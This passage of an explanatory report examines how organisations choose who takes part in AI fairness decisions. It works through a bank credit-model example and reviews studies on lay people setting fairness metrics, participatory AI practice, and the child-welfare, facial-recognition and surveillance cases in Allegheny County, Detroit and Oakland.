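It would be a mistake to give every factual question to professionals and every value question to affected people. How long a default stops someone from renting a flat is a factual question, and people who have defaulted may know more about it than the bank does. But an applicant who knows exactly how a refusal affected her is not therefore an authority on how much a stranger's default should count. She has a claim to be heard on that question because she bears one of the risks.

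Professionals also make value judgements when they answer factual questions, because accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one can cause harm. Philosophers of science call the risk of such harm inductive risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses it for a research challenge to predict people's life outcomes. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss useful ways to intervene. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money and harm the people they meant to help. The bank's data scientists face a similar choice when they decide whether tests on 200 immigrant borrowers are enough to call the model accurate for that group.

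### When professionals stand in for affected people

Choosing people for their knowledge can go wrong when an organisation treats knowing about a group as the same as belonging to it. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) draws on earlier research into agencies that rely on professional intermediaries, and finds evidence in the county's official documents that it substituted knowledge of a group for membership in it. When people at community meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, presenters explained that it used only data the county already owned. This explanation did not address whether the county should use those data to score families at all. The paper argues that the process filtered out such objections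 before participation began.

Organisations can waste professional knowledge too. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a university team developing a language model with help from experts in teaching. The experts said their short written answers did not fully convey their reasoning. A bank could make the same mistake by asking applicants to rate a refusal from 1 to 5. It would get a value for β but not the reasons behind it, such as whether the applicant lost a house or postponed a holiday.

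### The bank's parties on a grid

BSR's *Conducting Stakeholder Engagement*, a guide to consultation on generative AI, lists the tension between technical expertise and lived experience among the main challenges. How serious this tension is depends partly on whether the people most affected by a system also have professional training.

The grid below illustrates this for the bank by plotting impact against expertise. It does not come from a published framework. *Internal Stakeholder Mapping*, a worksheet on responsible AI, pairs similar questions about whom a project affects and who has useful expertise, but it covers only an organisation's own staff. Impact means how much the model could harm each person, and expertise means training or professional experience in lending, credit law or modelling.

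| | Little professional expertise | Substantial professional expertise |
|---|---|---|
| **High impact** | Refused applicants | |
| **Medium impact** | People with thin credit files | |
| **Low impact** | Shareholders | Data scientists, risk director, regulator, consumer group |

Two cells are empty. If the bank chose participants only for their professional expertise, it would exclude everyone the model affects most. It could include unusual individuals, such as a loan officer who was once refused a loan by another bank, but one such person could not represent all applicants. If lived experience counts as expertise, refused applicants and people with thin credit files both move to the right-hand column, leaving only the shareholders on the left.

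The next table compares the grid with the four-attribute version. Where a party has two totals, the first counts only harm the model does to the people it scores, and the second also counts harm to owners and staff.

| Party | Attributes | Impact | Relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 2 or 3 | Low | Little about individual lending decisions |
| Data scientists | 2 or 3 | Low | Models, data and error rates |
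| Risk director | 2 or 3 | Low | Lending and the cost of defaults to the bank |
| Regulator | 2 | Low | Credit law and the conduct of other lenders |
| Consumer group | 2 | Low | Law and complaints from many borrowers |
| Refused applicants | 2 | High | Effects of a refusal, errors in their own records |
| People with thin credit files | 1 | Medium | How people manage money outside the banks |

The approaches differ most on **shareholders**. The four-attribute version ranks them level with or above refused applicants because they have power and legitimacy, but the grid places them low on both axes. They have a better claim than the prison owner because the bank has obligations to them. But the risk director already answers for loan losses and can report what each option would cost, so giving a shareholder a seat would mostly duplicate the representation of that interest. Shareholders have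 a stronger case for a say in how much the bank spends on fairness overall.

**Data scientists** rank well on both attributes and expertise, but for different reasons. Part of their power comes from small choices that nobody else sees. If the bank recorded and reviewed those choices, the data scientists would lose some power but none of their skill. Their skill is the better reason to include them, but it also limits their role, since it covers the estimate of *p* and the number of errors but not the value of β.

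Refused applicants have the most at stake, but they appear to have little to contribute unless lived experience counts as expertise. If it does, they are the only party that is both heavily affected and knowledgeable. An applicant still may not know whether she would have repaid the loan, which is another reason to recruit refused applicants who later repaid a different lender.

**People with thin credit files** have only one attribute, the fewest of any group, and little professional expertise. But they have only one because managers have not considered them, so this is not good evidence that the bank can ignore them. The impact on them is second only to that on refused applicants, and it could rank higher if the grid counted total harm instead of harm per person, since there may be thousands of them. They never heard about the prescreening that passed them over, so they cannot describe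 it, but they can explain how someone who pays rent in cash and borrows from relatives keeps up with her payments. That knowledge is most useful for choosing the data, so the bank should ask them before it trains the model.

The other three parties are easier to classify. The risk director can explain what defaults cost the bank, and the regulator can explain what the law permits. The consumer group has seen more complaints than any single applicant, so it can identify patterns and help the bank find participants. But it should not replace the applicants, for the same reason that professionals should not have replaced families in Allegheny County.

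### Purpose, measurement and influence

The approaches also differ in what they are for and in what an organisation has to measure.

| | Salience | Impact | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict whose claims managers will put first | Find people whose rights or interests a system could damage | Find people who can answer a question |
| What to measure | Perceived power, legitimacy and urgency, sometimes with harm | Severity, probability and number of harms, and people's vulnerability | What a decision requires someone to know, and who knows it |
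| Who measures | Managers | The project team, which then checks with stakeholders | The project team, often relying on credentials |
| Typical failure | Rewards power and overlooks people whom managers have not noticed | Misses unforeseen harms, or includes nearly everyone | Treats skill as a right to decide, or lets professionals replace affected people |
| Influence of those chosen | Predicts their priority but does not assign them a role | Sometimes sets a level of involvement | Usually leaves it open |

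In practice, the approaches overlap. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, has teams assess stakeholders' interests, rights, vulnerabilities and advantages, considering how the system may affect them and how they may affect it. Assessing how stakeholders may affect the system is close to assessing their power. An Alan Turing Institute course describes participation as a way to fill gaps in a team's knowledge and lived experience, so a team that uses an impact framework may also choose some people for what they know.

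The organisation does most of the assessing in all three approaches, so none of them removes its discretion. A team can check degrees and publications, which may make expertise seem the most objective criterion, but lived experience has no equivalent credential. Partnership on AI notes that a company may be unable to verify someone's social identity without violating the law or their privacy. A bank can check lived experience more easily than most organisations because its records show whom it refused, but they do not show whom the refusal affected most.

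Whichever approach an organisation uses, it needs to decide separately how much influence participants will have. The Turing researchers describe four levels, from informing people to empowering them. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) uses three: consultation, which resembles ordinary user research; inclusion, which gives all stakeholders some influence over the product; and collaboration, which lets them help determine its purpose through a long-term partnership. The EU's AI Act leaves this choice largely to companies, since it only encourages them to involve stakeholders in design through voluntary commitments.

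In its 2025 guidance, Partnership on AI prompts companies to decide whether participants can veto a product or change the process while it is under way. But it also acknowledges that the company can end the engagement at any time and use the results as it sees fit. Park argues that if community members have no direct part in decisions, the staff who deal with them need the authority to act in their interests. Otherwise, people are likely to see the exercise as "participant washing", in which a company exaggerates minimal engagement to look more inclusive.

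Impact is the best basis for choosing who should help answer value questions. For the gap in approval rates, the participants should include refused applicants from both groups and borrowers who have defaulted, since different errors affect them. Expertise is the best basis for assigning factual questions. The data scientists can estimate the errors at each size of gap, the outside researcher can check their work, and people with direct experience can correct assumptions about how those errors affect people.

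Salience is most useful for anticipating how managers will treat the participants. Before the group meets, the bank could use the model to predict that managers will listen closely to shareholders and may forget people with thin credit files. It could then put prescreening on the agenda and ask the risk director to submit the shareholders' costs in writing with the other evidence.

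## Studies in which affected people made fairness decisions

Giving refused applicants a say in choosing the metric or threshold only makes sense if people without AI training can make such choices. Five experiments provide evidence on whether they can. Yuri Nakao, a researcher at Fujitsu, is an author of all five, and the three most detailed come from one team, based mainly at the University of Glasgow, that used the same credit data each time. Agreement among the experiments is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

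### Choosing features, metrics and thresholds

The bank's list of fairness decisions came from a credit-rating study by Luo and colleagues, in which 30 people made those decisions themselves. They used social media and university channels to recruit only people with no training or work experience in AI. All but one participant had a degree, and 14 had applied for a loan. Each spent nearly two hours with a researcher and received a £15 voucher.

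The participants worked with the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 people by 20 features, and a simple model that rated people's credit as good or bad with 76% accuracy. A prototype tool explained the model and eight fairness metrics in plain language. Participants chose and ranked the features on which the model should not discriminate. They then matched each feature with a metric, or made up their own, and set the most unfairness they would accept, from 0% to 100%. Finally, they could change their ranking.

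The study's results cover 26 of the 30 participants. The other four thought fairness meant judging people on whether they could afford the loan. Luo and colleagues left them out because this view concerns what information a model should use, not how its results differ between people.

Experts who work with this dataset usually check three features: age, gender and whether someone is a foreign worker. The 26 participants chose six of the 20 features on average, and every feature except the size of the loan was chosen at least once. Gender and foreign worker status got 21 votes each, and age got 20. The next most common choices were whether the applicant had a telephone (15), the number of dependents (12) and the purpose of the loan (10). One participant called the telephone question "just nonsense". Eighteen participants still ranked gender, age or foreign worker status first, so the group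 mostly added to the experts' list instead of replacing it.

Participants thought many of the features they added had nothing to do with repaying a loan. The study didn't separate this factual belief from their views on whether a bank should hold such features against an applicant, so some participants might have dropped a feature if they had learned that it predicted repayment.

Participants chose counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times out of 128. This metric requires a person's rating to stay the same when only one feature changes. Participants made up their own metric 28 times, mostly by combining existing ones, and chose equal opportunity 20 times. Nobody chose demographic parity, one of the metrics experts use most. Twenty participants used different metrics for different features.

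Participants also set strict thresholds. Five people assessed fairness towards foreign workers using equalised odds, which compares groups separately among people with good credit and people with bad credit. They accepted an average gap of 3.2%, far below the usual ten percentage points. The 6% average for age under counterfactual fairness is not comparable, because it measures how many people's ratings would change if their age did.

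Participants could choose a strict threshold without giving anything up. In the bank's example, each point taken off the gap adds an error, but participants did not have to weigh a smaller gap against extra refusals or defaults in their tasks. Thresholds this low are also hard to apply to small groups. The test data covered 200 applicants, and in a group of 25, one different rating changes the approval rate by four points.

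No experts took part in the study, which weakens its contrast with experts. Luo and colleagues took their account of expert practice from earlier literature, which describes people working under legal and commercial constraints. Experts with two hours, the same tool and no employer to satisfy might also have chosen six features and a 3% threshold.

The study shows that people without AI training can do this work with help. All the participants finished, and the researchers could check from their spoken reasoning that they had understood the metrics. Nine said that the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand. But at this pace, one-to-one sessions with 100 applicants would take more than 180 hours.

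### Writing fairness criteria from scratch

In a 2026 follow-up, Luo and colleagues asked 18 people without AI training what fairness meant to them before showing them any metrics. The participants then saw cards explaining eight existing metrics, which the researchers presented as examples only. The participants used a new prototype, with a researcher's help, to turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check and to see whether a credit model met them. The sessions took about 95 minutes and produced 47 criteria.

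| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | Unskilled workers with good credit are as likely to get a good rating as other workers with good credit |
| Existing metrics combined | 8 | Changing an applicant's gender never changes the rating, and men and women get good ratings at the same rate |
| A new measure of results | 6 | The share of people with good credit whom the model rates as bad |
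| A rule about what the model uses | 18 | The model must not learn from gender, foreign worker status or telephone |

The largest category, which the earlier study lacked, covers rules about what the model may use or how much weight it may give a feature. Twelve of the 18 participants wrote at least one such rule. The four people left out of the earlier analysis also cared about what goes into a model, so their view may be common. A bank that offers applicants only a choice of features, metrics and thresholds will miss people who object to how it reaches its decisions.

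All 47 criteria could be put in a form a computer can check. The prototype could not handle the ten that excluded features from training or the three based on the model's error rate, so the researchers wrote code for those during the sessions.

Details can change when a participant's idea of fairness is turned into a formula. One participant wanted foreign workers to have the same chance of a good rating as other workers, among those with bad credit and short loans. The paper describes short loans as lasting up to a year, but its formula covers durations from 0 to 24. Durations in the dataset are in months, so the formula includes loans of up to two years.

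A criterion that a computer can check may still not do what its author wants. Rules that exclude gender will not prevent unequal results, since other features can act as proxies for it, though they do satisfy someone who objects to the bank using her gender at all, whatever the results. The three error-rate criteria measure wrongful refusals, which matter a great deal to applicants. But a bank could meet them by approving everyone, including people who will default, so they need a second criterion.

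The cards may have influenced the participants, since 23 of the 47 criteria used metrics from the cards. Demographic parity, which nobody chose in the earlier study, was part of the most common combination in this one, though only two people used that combination. With samples this small, the popularity of a single metric is weak evidence of what applicants in general want.

Thirteen of the 18 participants looked for bias by imagining themselves in someone else's position, and five drew on disadvantages of their own. One of the five said, "I'm an immigrant. I was rejected before for that reason", and set out to guard against bias by nationality or race. Choosing participants by impact is meant to find this kind of knowledge, but the study did not select for it. Twelve participants had previously been approved for a loan, so a panel of refused applicants might rely less on imagination.

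Afterwards, participants averaged 89 out of 100 on a ten-question test of fairness concepts. They didn't take the test beforehand, so the study didn't measure how much they had learned. They rated the mental demand at about 12 on a 21-point scale but the overall workload at 7.

### Negotiating a shared choice

A bank needs one policy, so participants who disagree must agree on one or let someone else decide. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, tested a process in which people learn about fairness metrics, state their preferences, review the metrics together and negotiate. Their 18 participants had no AI background and an average age of 28. In individual one-hour sessions, each participant explored eight metrics for the same credit data and ranked their top three.

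Even this fairly uniform group disagreed about which fairness measure to put first. Seven people chose conditional statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same type of job. Six chose counterfactual fairness, and five chose consistency, under which similar applicants get similar ratings. Two people are in both of these counts because they ranked the two measures equal first. Equal opportunity and equalised odds got one first place each.

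Their thresholds were less strict than those in the 26-person study. For gaps between groups defined by a single feature, such as gender, the average threshold was 9.3%. Nine people set theirs below the usual ten points, five at exactly ten and four above. For groups defined by a combination of features, such as young women, the average was 13%. These participants set one threshold for each broad category of fairness, while those in the other study set one for each feature, and people may be stricter when they have a particular feature in mind. A bank should not assume that applicants will always want a smaller gap than experts do.

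The researchers then formed three teams of six, deliberately mixing people with different preferences, and gave each an hour to reach a unanimous decision. One person missed the session. The last column of the table compares each team's decision with its members' own rankings.

| Team | How it decided | Result | Members whose first choice was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority votes, then discussion | Conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness as a backup | 2 of 6 |
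| 2 | Unanimous compromise after a deadlock | Conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness and consistency as backups | 1 of 6 |
| 3 | A debate dominated by a few members | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity | 1 of 5 |

Few participants changed their minds during discussion. In team 2, each member explained their top three metrics and demonstrated them on the tool, but nobody changed position. The team also tried voting, but failed to reach a decision because it accepted only unanimous results. Team 1 voted out the least popular metrics, then split three against three over the remaining two. Preferences changed most in team 3, where one member persuaded the others that the bank should first make sure that age, gender and foreign worker status did not affect anyone's rating.

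The teams reached agreement mainly by keeping several metrics. For 13 of the 17 people who negotiated, the final result included their first choice or one of two tied first choices. Some of the others had to change their positions considerably. For example, one member of team 1 ended up supporting counterfactual fairness, which had not been among their top three.

This approach leaves hard choices for later. The reported agreements cover which metrics to use and how to rank them, but not how large a gap to accept. A bank that adopted team 2's three metrics would still need to set a threshold for each. If a change to the model improved one metric and worsened another, the ranking would help, but the bank would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

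Team 1's backup also depends on complaints. One member proposed using conditional statistical parity for everyone and applying counterfactual fairness when someone objects. This is a sensible way to give refused applicants a second check, but it would not help people whom prescreening passes over.

### Combining preferences with weights

A bank could also combine preferences by formula instead of negotiation, which can produce a different policy from the same people. Luo and colleagues tried a formula that gave each participant's first choice three points, the second two and the third one. Conditional statistical parity scored highest with 36, followed by consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. In the negotiations, however, all three teams kept counterfactual fairness and only one kept consistency.

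Points choose among metrics, whereas weights can build several into the model's training. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, define eight metrics by combining three choices:

- whether to compare matched individuals or whole groups
- whether to accept existing differences between groups as legitimate or treat them as disadvantages to correct
- whether to count everyone or only those who truly qualify

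Each metric is a ratio, and a value of 1 means equal treatment. Stakeholders give each metric a weight, and training then looks for the model that minimises

*L* − λ(*w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + … + *w*₈*R*₈),

where *L* measures prediction errors, each *R* is a fairness ratio, each *w* is its weight, and λ sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. If refused applicants cared only about the first metric and the consumer group only about the second, the bank could give each a weight of one half.

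A weighted sum lets a good result on one metric make up for a bad one on another. With equal weights, ratios of 0.95 and 0.65 average 0.80, the same as two ratios of 0.80, although 0.65 indicates a serious gap. In the follow-up study, the prototype offered participants weights, but all eight criteria that combined metrics required every metric to pass. Weights would have permitted trade-offs that these participants had ruled out.

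Weights are also hard to interpret. In some of Rahman and colleagues' tests, a metric improved when they shifted a little of its weight to another metric, so someone who cares about only one metric may get a better result by not giving it all the weight. On the German Credit data, the trade-off between fairness and accuracy was erratic, probably because the dataset is small.

Rahman and colleagues did not involve any stakeholders. For a case study on predicting reoffending, they inferred from the literature what public safety advocates, civil rights organisations and social workers would want, and they call these inferences hypothetical. The method can help a bank apply its participants' priorities, but the bank has to find out what those priorities are some other way.

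### Whether it matters who is chosen

The earliest of the five experiments, reported in the Japanese conference abstract *利害関係者ごとに異なるAIの指標に対する選好のクラウドソーシングによる統合方法の検討* (Yokota and Nakao, 2022), tested whether people's roles affect their preferences. Yokota and Nakao randomly assigned 739 US residents to four stakeholder groups. Each person ranked five models, described by four metrics, from their group's point of view. The groups picked models that suited their assigned roles. Some participants also read a detailed description of the other groups, but this did not change their choices.

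Roles were assigned at random, so they probably caused the differences. This supports the idea that a panel of applicants and a panel of bank managers would choose different metrics. But the participants were only playing these roles, so the survey shows what people think a role requires, which may differ from what people who hold it want. The finding about descriptions suggests that sending the risk director a summary of applicants' concerns may not change his mind.

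A later survey looked at people's real positions. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) analysed responses from 837 US crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. The scenario was a job-matching site. In each of twenty rounds, participants saw ten applicants' race, expertise and whether they had been hired, and chose the better of two models' predictions. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each person valued four performance metrics and three fairness metrics, and then sorted people into five clusters.

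The two largest clusters, with 89% of participants, did not lean particularly for or against the fairness metrics. The other three did, but had only 41, 29 and 22 members. Being an employer or an employee made little difference to which cluster a participant was in. Employees were 47% of the sample, 45% of the largest cluster and 49% of the second largest. Their share was noticeably higher only in the smallest cluster, where they were 14 of 22 members.

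This seems to suggest that it hardly matters whether a panel consists of employers or employees, but the survey is weak evidence for that. Nearly 95% of participants said they had helped develop a machine-learning model, so few were lay people. The method also had to estimate seven preferences per person from 20 choices, and several of the metrics tend to rise and fall together. The two large clusters were almost equal in size and had opposite preferences on two such metrics, precision and specificity. Random answers could produce much the same pattern, so noise might have hidden real differences between employers and employees.

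The survey doesn't contradict the Glasgow studies either. The Glasgow participants were told to assess fairness, while the crowdworkers only had to say which model was better. Someone may set a strict fairness threshold when asked for one and still pick a model for its accuracy when nobody mentions fairness.

None of the five experiments compared panels chosen by salience, impact and expertise, and a search of recent preprints found no other study that did. The Glasgow participants were people a credit model might one day assess, as are most adults. None were recruited because a bank had refused them or they had defaulted, and their choices did not affect any real loan. The studies therefore cannot show whether people with more at stake would choose differently, or whether a bank would act on their choices.

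A direct test would ask several panels of each kind to choose a threshold, giving them all the same model and the same figures for refusals and defaults at each gap size. It would need several because panels of the same kind could disagree, as the EARN teams did about which metric should come first, even though they came from a single pool of participants.

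## How companies and governments choose participants in practice

Researchers decided who would judge the model in the credit experiments, but in most other projects the people building the system choose the participants. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that had used participatory methods and found that project leads had chosen the participants in 74 of them. One person interviewed for the study described the recruitment method as "just talk to some of your friends".

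The leads also controlled the agenda. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds. Most of the bank's fairness decisions concern these parts of the system. None of the projects let participants decide against using AI, though a review of AI projects could easily miss such cases, since a project that participants stopped might never produce a paper. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 asked only once.

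Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had written these papers, many of whom had wanted to do more. They blamed short timelines, small budgets and targets set by senior managers. Some had to include people they had not planned to invite, such as a project's sponsors.

### Recruitment

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) studied how 37 participatory AI projects found their participants. Researchers started recruitment in 24 projects and participants started it in five. Future users of the system took part in 24 projects, but people the system would make decisions about took part in only 14. Some projects left groups out because those groups were hard to engage or because their connection to the system was less direct, as with the patients of hospital staff who would use a tool. A bank that followed this reasoning would consult its loan officers but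 not its loan applicants.

Only 17 of the 37 projects explained how they recruited every group. Ten mentioned personal networks, but all five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on theirs. Published papers may therefore understate how often participants come from researchers' own networks, though this evidence is weak because there were only five interviewees and the team already knew of all of them. One interviewee warned that staying "too close to home" means hearing from the same people with the same interests.

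Published work rarely mentions failed recruitment. One interviewee described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a single collaboration. Suppose the bank invites 500 rejected applicants to join a panel and 12 agree. The bank can truthfully report that it consulted 12 rejected applicants, but the 488 who declined or never replied may include those who trust it least. Kim and colleagues want projects to record refusals to participate for this reason.

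The 37 projects were chosen for variety, partly from earlier reviews, including the one by Delgado and colleagues. The two reviews therefore overlap, and neither shows how common these practices are across the industry.

### What guidance expects and what companies do

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) studied commercial practice directly. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups, to find out what good stakeholder involvement should do. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. The last column of the table gives Kallina and colleagues' own estimate of how far current practice delivers each benefit.

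| Expected benefit | Organisations that expect it | Contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting decision power towards affected people | 26 of 29 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting in which people will use the system | 26 of 29 | Medium, for a limited group |
| Anticipating risks | 22 of 29 | Medium, for a limited group |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 of 29 | Very low |
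| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 of 29 | Low, for a limited group |

The limited group of participants consists mostly of people who matter to sales or legal compliance. Asked about one system they had worked on, 58% of respondents said they had involved its typical users and 23% had involved experts in the field. Only 11% had involved people whom the system affected but who did not use it, although 32% said their system affected such people. These non-users therefore had no part in at least about two-thirds of the systems that affected them. Only 4% of respondents had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it.

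Kallina and colleagues also tested whether companies were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. Only about 14 respondents had involved affected non-users, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. If there is no difference, that would be a serious failure by the standards of any impact framework.

The pattern resembles what the 1997 salience model predicts, since customers have material power and regulators can impose penalties. But the survey did not measure power, legitimacy or urgency, so it does not test the model.

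Guidance and practice differ partly because they grew out of different traditions. Software companies have consulted customers for decades to make products easier to use and sell. Many now do the same with AI and call it stakeholder involvement, so they may not think they are departing from the guidance. The most common reason respondents gave for involving people was to understand their needs (58%). Only 11% wanted to give affected people a say.

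Companies also have reasons to avoid hearing stakeholders' views. Eight of the ten interviewees said these views could conflict with commercial interests, and seven said they could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad press.

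Outsiders can change less when they are involved late. Eight interviewees said most outside involvement came late, usually once there was something to show. Nearly all described objectives set by management or a client, and none had worked out an objective with users or affected people. At the bank, late involvement might mean asking refused applicants to test the wording of a refusal letter after the risk director had set the cut-off.

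Developers helped decide whom to involve in 44% of cases, senior executives and company lawyers in 35% each, and an ethics lead in only 14%. These figures come from a convenience sample, with 99 of the 130 respondents recruited through a paid research platform. The recruitment materials mentioned stakeholder involvement, so they probably attracted people interested in it, and involvement may be even weaker in ordinary practice.

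Other research finds a similar preference for professionals. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of studies, reports that healthcare AI teams consult clinicians and medical ethicists, and that companies increasingly bring in policy experts. Work with outsiders, including data labelers, still involves considerable friction.

### "Stakeholders" in UK technology policy

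Governments also have to decide whom to hear when they write rules for technology, but they may use the word "stakeholder" without saying whom they chose. *Who's at stake?* (Taylor, Vollmer and colleagues, 2025) examined 194 technology policy documents that UK public bodies published between 2017 and early 2023. Of the 141 documents that used the word, 81% used it at least once without describing who the stakeholders were, and 54% never named even a type of stakeholder.

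Documents on business named specific stakeholders most often. Vaguer phrases, such as "diverse" or "wider" stakeholders, tended to appear in promises about future engagement. Taylor and colleagues argue that such phrases make a policy look inclusive without committing anyone to include a particular group. They think those left out are often the people technology affects most, such as users and people marginalised by race, class or gender.

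Just over half of the citations in the documents (50.4%) were to other UK government sources, compared with 15% to industry, 13% to academia and 7% to civil society. The government share rose from 58% in the National AI Strategy to 79% in the action plan that followed a year later, which suggests that outsiders have a better chance of influence early on.

Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. A department might change a policy after meeting a disability charity but never cite the charity, and departments naturally cite their own earlier policies. The word counts support the narrower conclusion that readers often cannot tell who took part.

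Some documents did better, including reports by the Children's Commissioner, who represents children's interests. These reports were among those that relied most on civil society sources, and they referred to "children" and "parents" instead of "stakeholders". Taylor and colleagues recommend that policymakers stop using the word "stakeholder". A bank could follow this advice by replacing "we consulted stakeholders" with "we consulted nine shareholders and one refused applicant", which would at least let readers see the imbalance.

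### Objections that fit no category

A public agency can listen to people and still leave their main point out of its records. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, the paper on Allegheny County's child welfare tool, calls this the "legibility trap". An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it sets the categories for its records through procurement terms, review templates and reporting formats before it meets anyone. An objection to the whole system does not fit these categories, so the agency leaves it out or records it as something milder.

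Suppose the bank's feedback form asks applicants whether they prefer a gap of five points or ten. An applicant who thinks the bank should not use automated scores at all cannot say so on the form. The bank may then report that she expressed no preference, although she objects to something more basic than the size of the gap. Unlike the Swedish planners, who sorted residents' comments after receiving them, the bank never receives her comment.

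The paper analyses 22 documents from three places. In Allegheny County, an official question-and-answer document presents six project meetings as evidence of community engagement but does not report what people said there. None of the documents shows families as participants. The process evaluation lists staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge.

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Affected people did speak in September 2020, when the council considered extending the contract. The activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and one member explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. According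 to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, the council treated a claim about racial injustice as a preference that could be outweighed.

The Detroit example is less convincing than the Allegheny one. A council can understand an objection and still reject it, and the news report the paper cites for the exchange did preserve Petty's words. Three deliberately chosen cases also can't show how often agencies lose objections in this way. But hearing people without responding to them is still harmful. Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning, and the paper argues that repeated consultation without a real answer wears down people's ability to take part in politics.

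### People without a formal role

Some people contribute to AI systems without any dealings with the companies that build them. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 people who influence AI but have no direct contract with an AI system. They were researchers, developers, activists and people who supply or label data. The study sets out three conditions for meaningful participation, each of which depends on the one before:

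- **Informedness:** people know enough to decide whether to take part.
- **Consent:** they can agree or refuse without coercion.
- **Agency:** they can shape the result and the terms on which they take part.

A volunteer moderator of an online community knew that its posts were used to train language models, but she could refuse only by leaving the community. A paid content moderator took a job that her employer described as slightly challenging, and then had to watch violent videos of a war in her home country. She had not realised that her work was training an AI system. A mental health specialist who labelled data for an AI company had better terms, because she could turn down sessions that she found too distressing.

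At the bank, people with thin credit files are not even informed. A refused applicant who joins a panel may be informed and willing, but she has no agency if the risk director can ignore the panel's threshold.

The conditions are hard to meet on a large scale. Researchers interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues could explain a project to people in a workshop but could not reach everyone whose writing was in a training dataset. One wrote public articles about language models but could not know whether the people whose data she used would read them. Ajmani and colleagues recruited their 12 interviewees through researchers' groups, campaigners' mailing lists and moderators' forums, so the interviewees probably know more about AI than most people who supply data.

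### How the rater can decide the result

Suppose the bank has one free seat on its panel and must choose between a shareholder and an applicant. It uses the four-attribute version and rates each candidate from 0 to 5 on every attribute. The risk director and the consumer group agree on the shareholder's ratings but not on the applicant's.

| Candidate | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Harm | Total |
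|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Refused applicant, as the risk director rates her | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Refused applicant, as the consumer group rates her | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The two raters disagree only about whether the applicant's complaint is proper. Even if both are honest, that disagreement is enough to decide who gets the seat.

If the risk director multiplied his ratings, as Boesso and Kumar did in their survey, instead of adding them, the applicant would win by 24 to 20. He could therefore choose the winner by choosing the formula, without changing any ratings. He also draws up the list of candidates, and if he leaves out people with thin files, nobody will rate them.

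None of these studies observed anyone rating attributes, so they show who controls the choice of participants but not how often raters abuse that control. Much exclusion probably happens for more ordinary reasons. The researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed wanted broader groups but lacked time, money or contacts. One left out a group because obstacles such as ethics approval could have added years to the study. Better checks on the rater would not have helped there, but a larger recruitment budget might have.

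### Checks on the rater

An organisation could ask an independent body to rate its stakeholders' salience. Nobody seems to have tested this, but Oakland, California, has a comparable arrangement for police surveillance. Before approving a new surveillance technology, the city council must consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs.

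*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* identifies four features of Oakland's law that gave participation some force. The law established the power to refuse before any particular consultation began, the reviewers were independent of the police, the city bore the burden of proof, and the police had to report every year. The commission only advises, so the council holds the power to refuse.

The commission's independence did not guarantee it access to information. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to provide documents the commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to pursue its requests. If the bank did not disclose its prescreening rules, an outside rater there would have the same problem and might never learn that people with thin files were affected. The evidence on Oakland, which consists of laws, reports, meeting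 records and material from the lawsuit, shows that the city had stronger duties than Allegheny County, but not that it bought less surveillance technology or treated people more fairly.

If the bank published its ratings and its formula, outsiders could see that the seat depended on one judgement about legitimacy. In the UK study, documents that named the groups involved also tended to cite a wider range of sources, which indirectly supports openness. But departments that consult widely may just have more groups to name.

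Publication can also become a formality, as with Allegheny County's count of six meetings. To be useful, the bank's record would have to include the groups the bank considered and rejected, its reasons, and any objections to using the model at all. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* similarly recommends that agencies publish dissenting testimony and any demands that a system not be deployed.

**A right to contest exclusion** would let a refused applicant appeal if the bank rated her below a shareholder. None of these studies tested such a right. Without one, excluded people have to apply pressure from outside the organisation. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a paper on why organisations abandon AI systems, distinguishes feedback that organisations ask for from resistance and collective action, which are harder to ignore. It notes that the requested feedback often comes only from people with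 commercial ties to the system.

The right would help people with thin files only if a consumer group could appeal on their behalf and someone other than the risk director heard the appeal.

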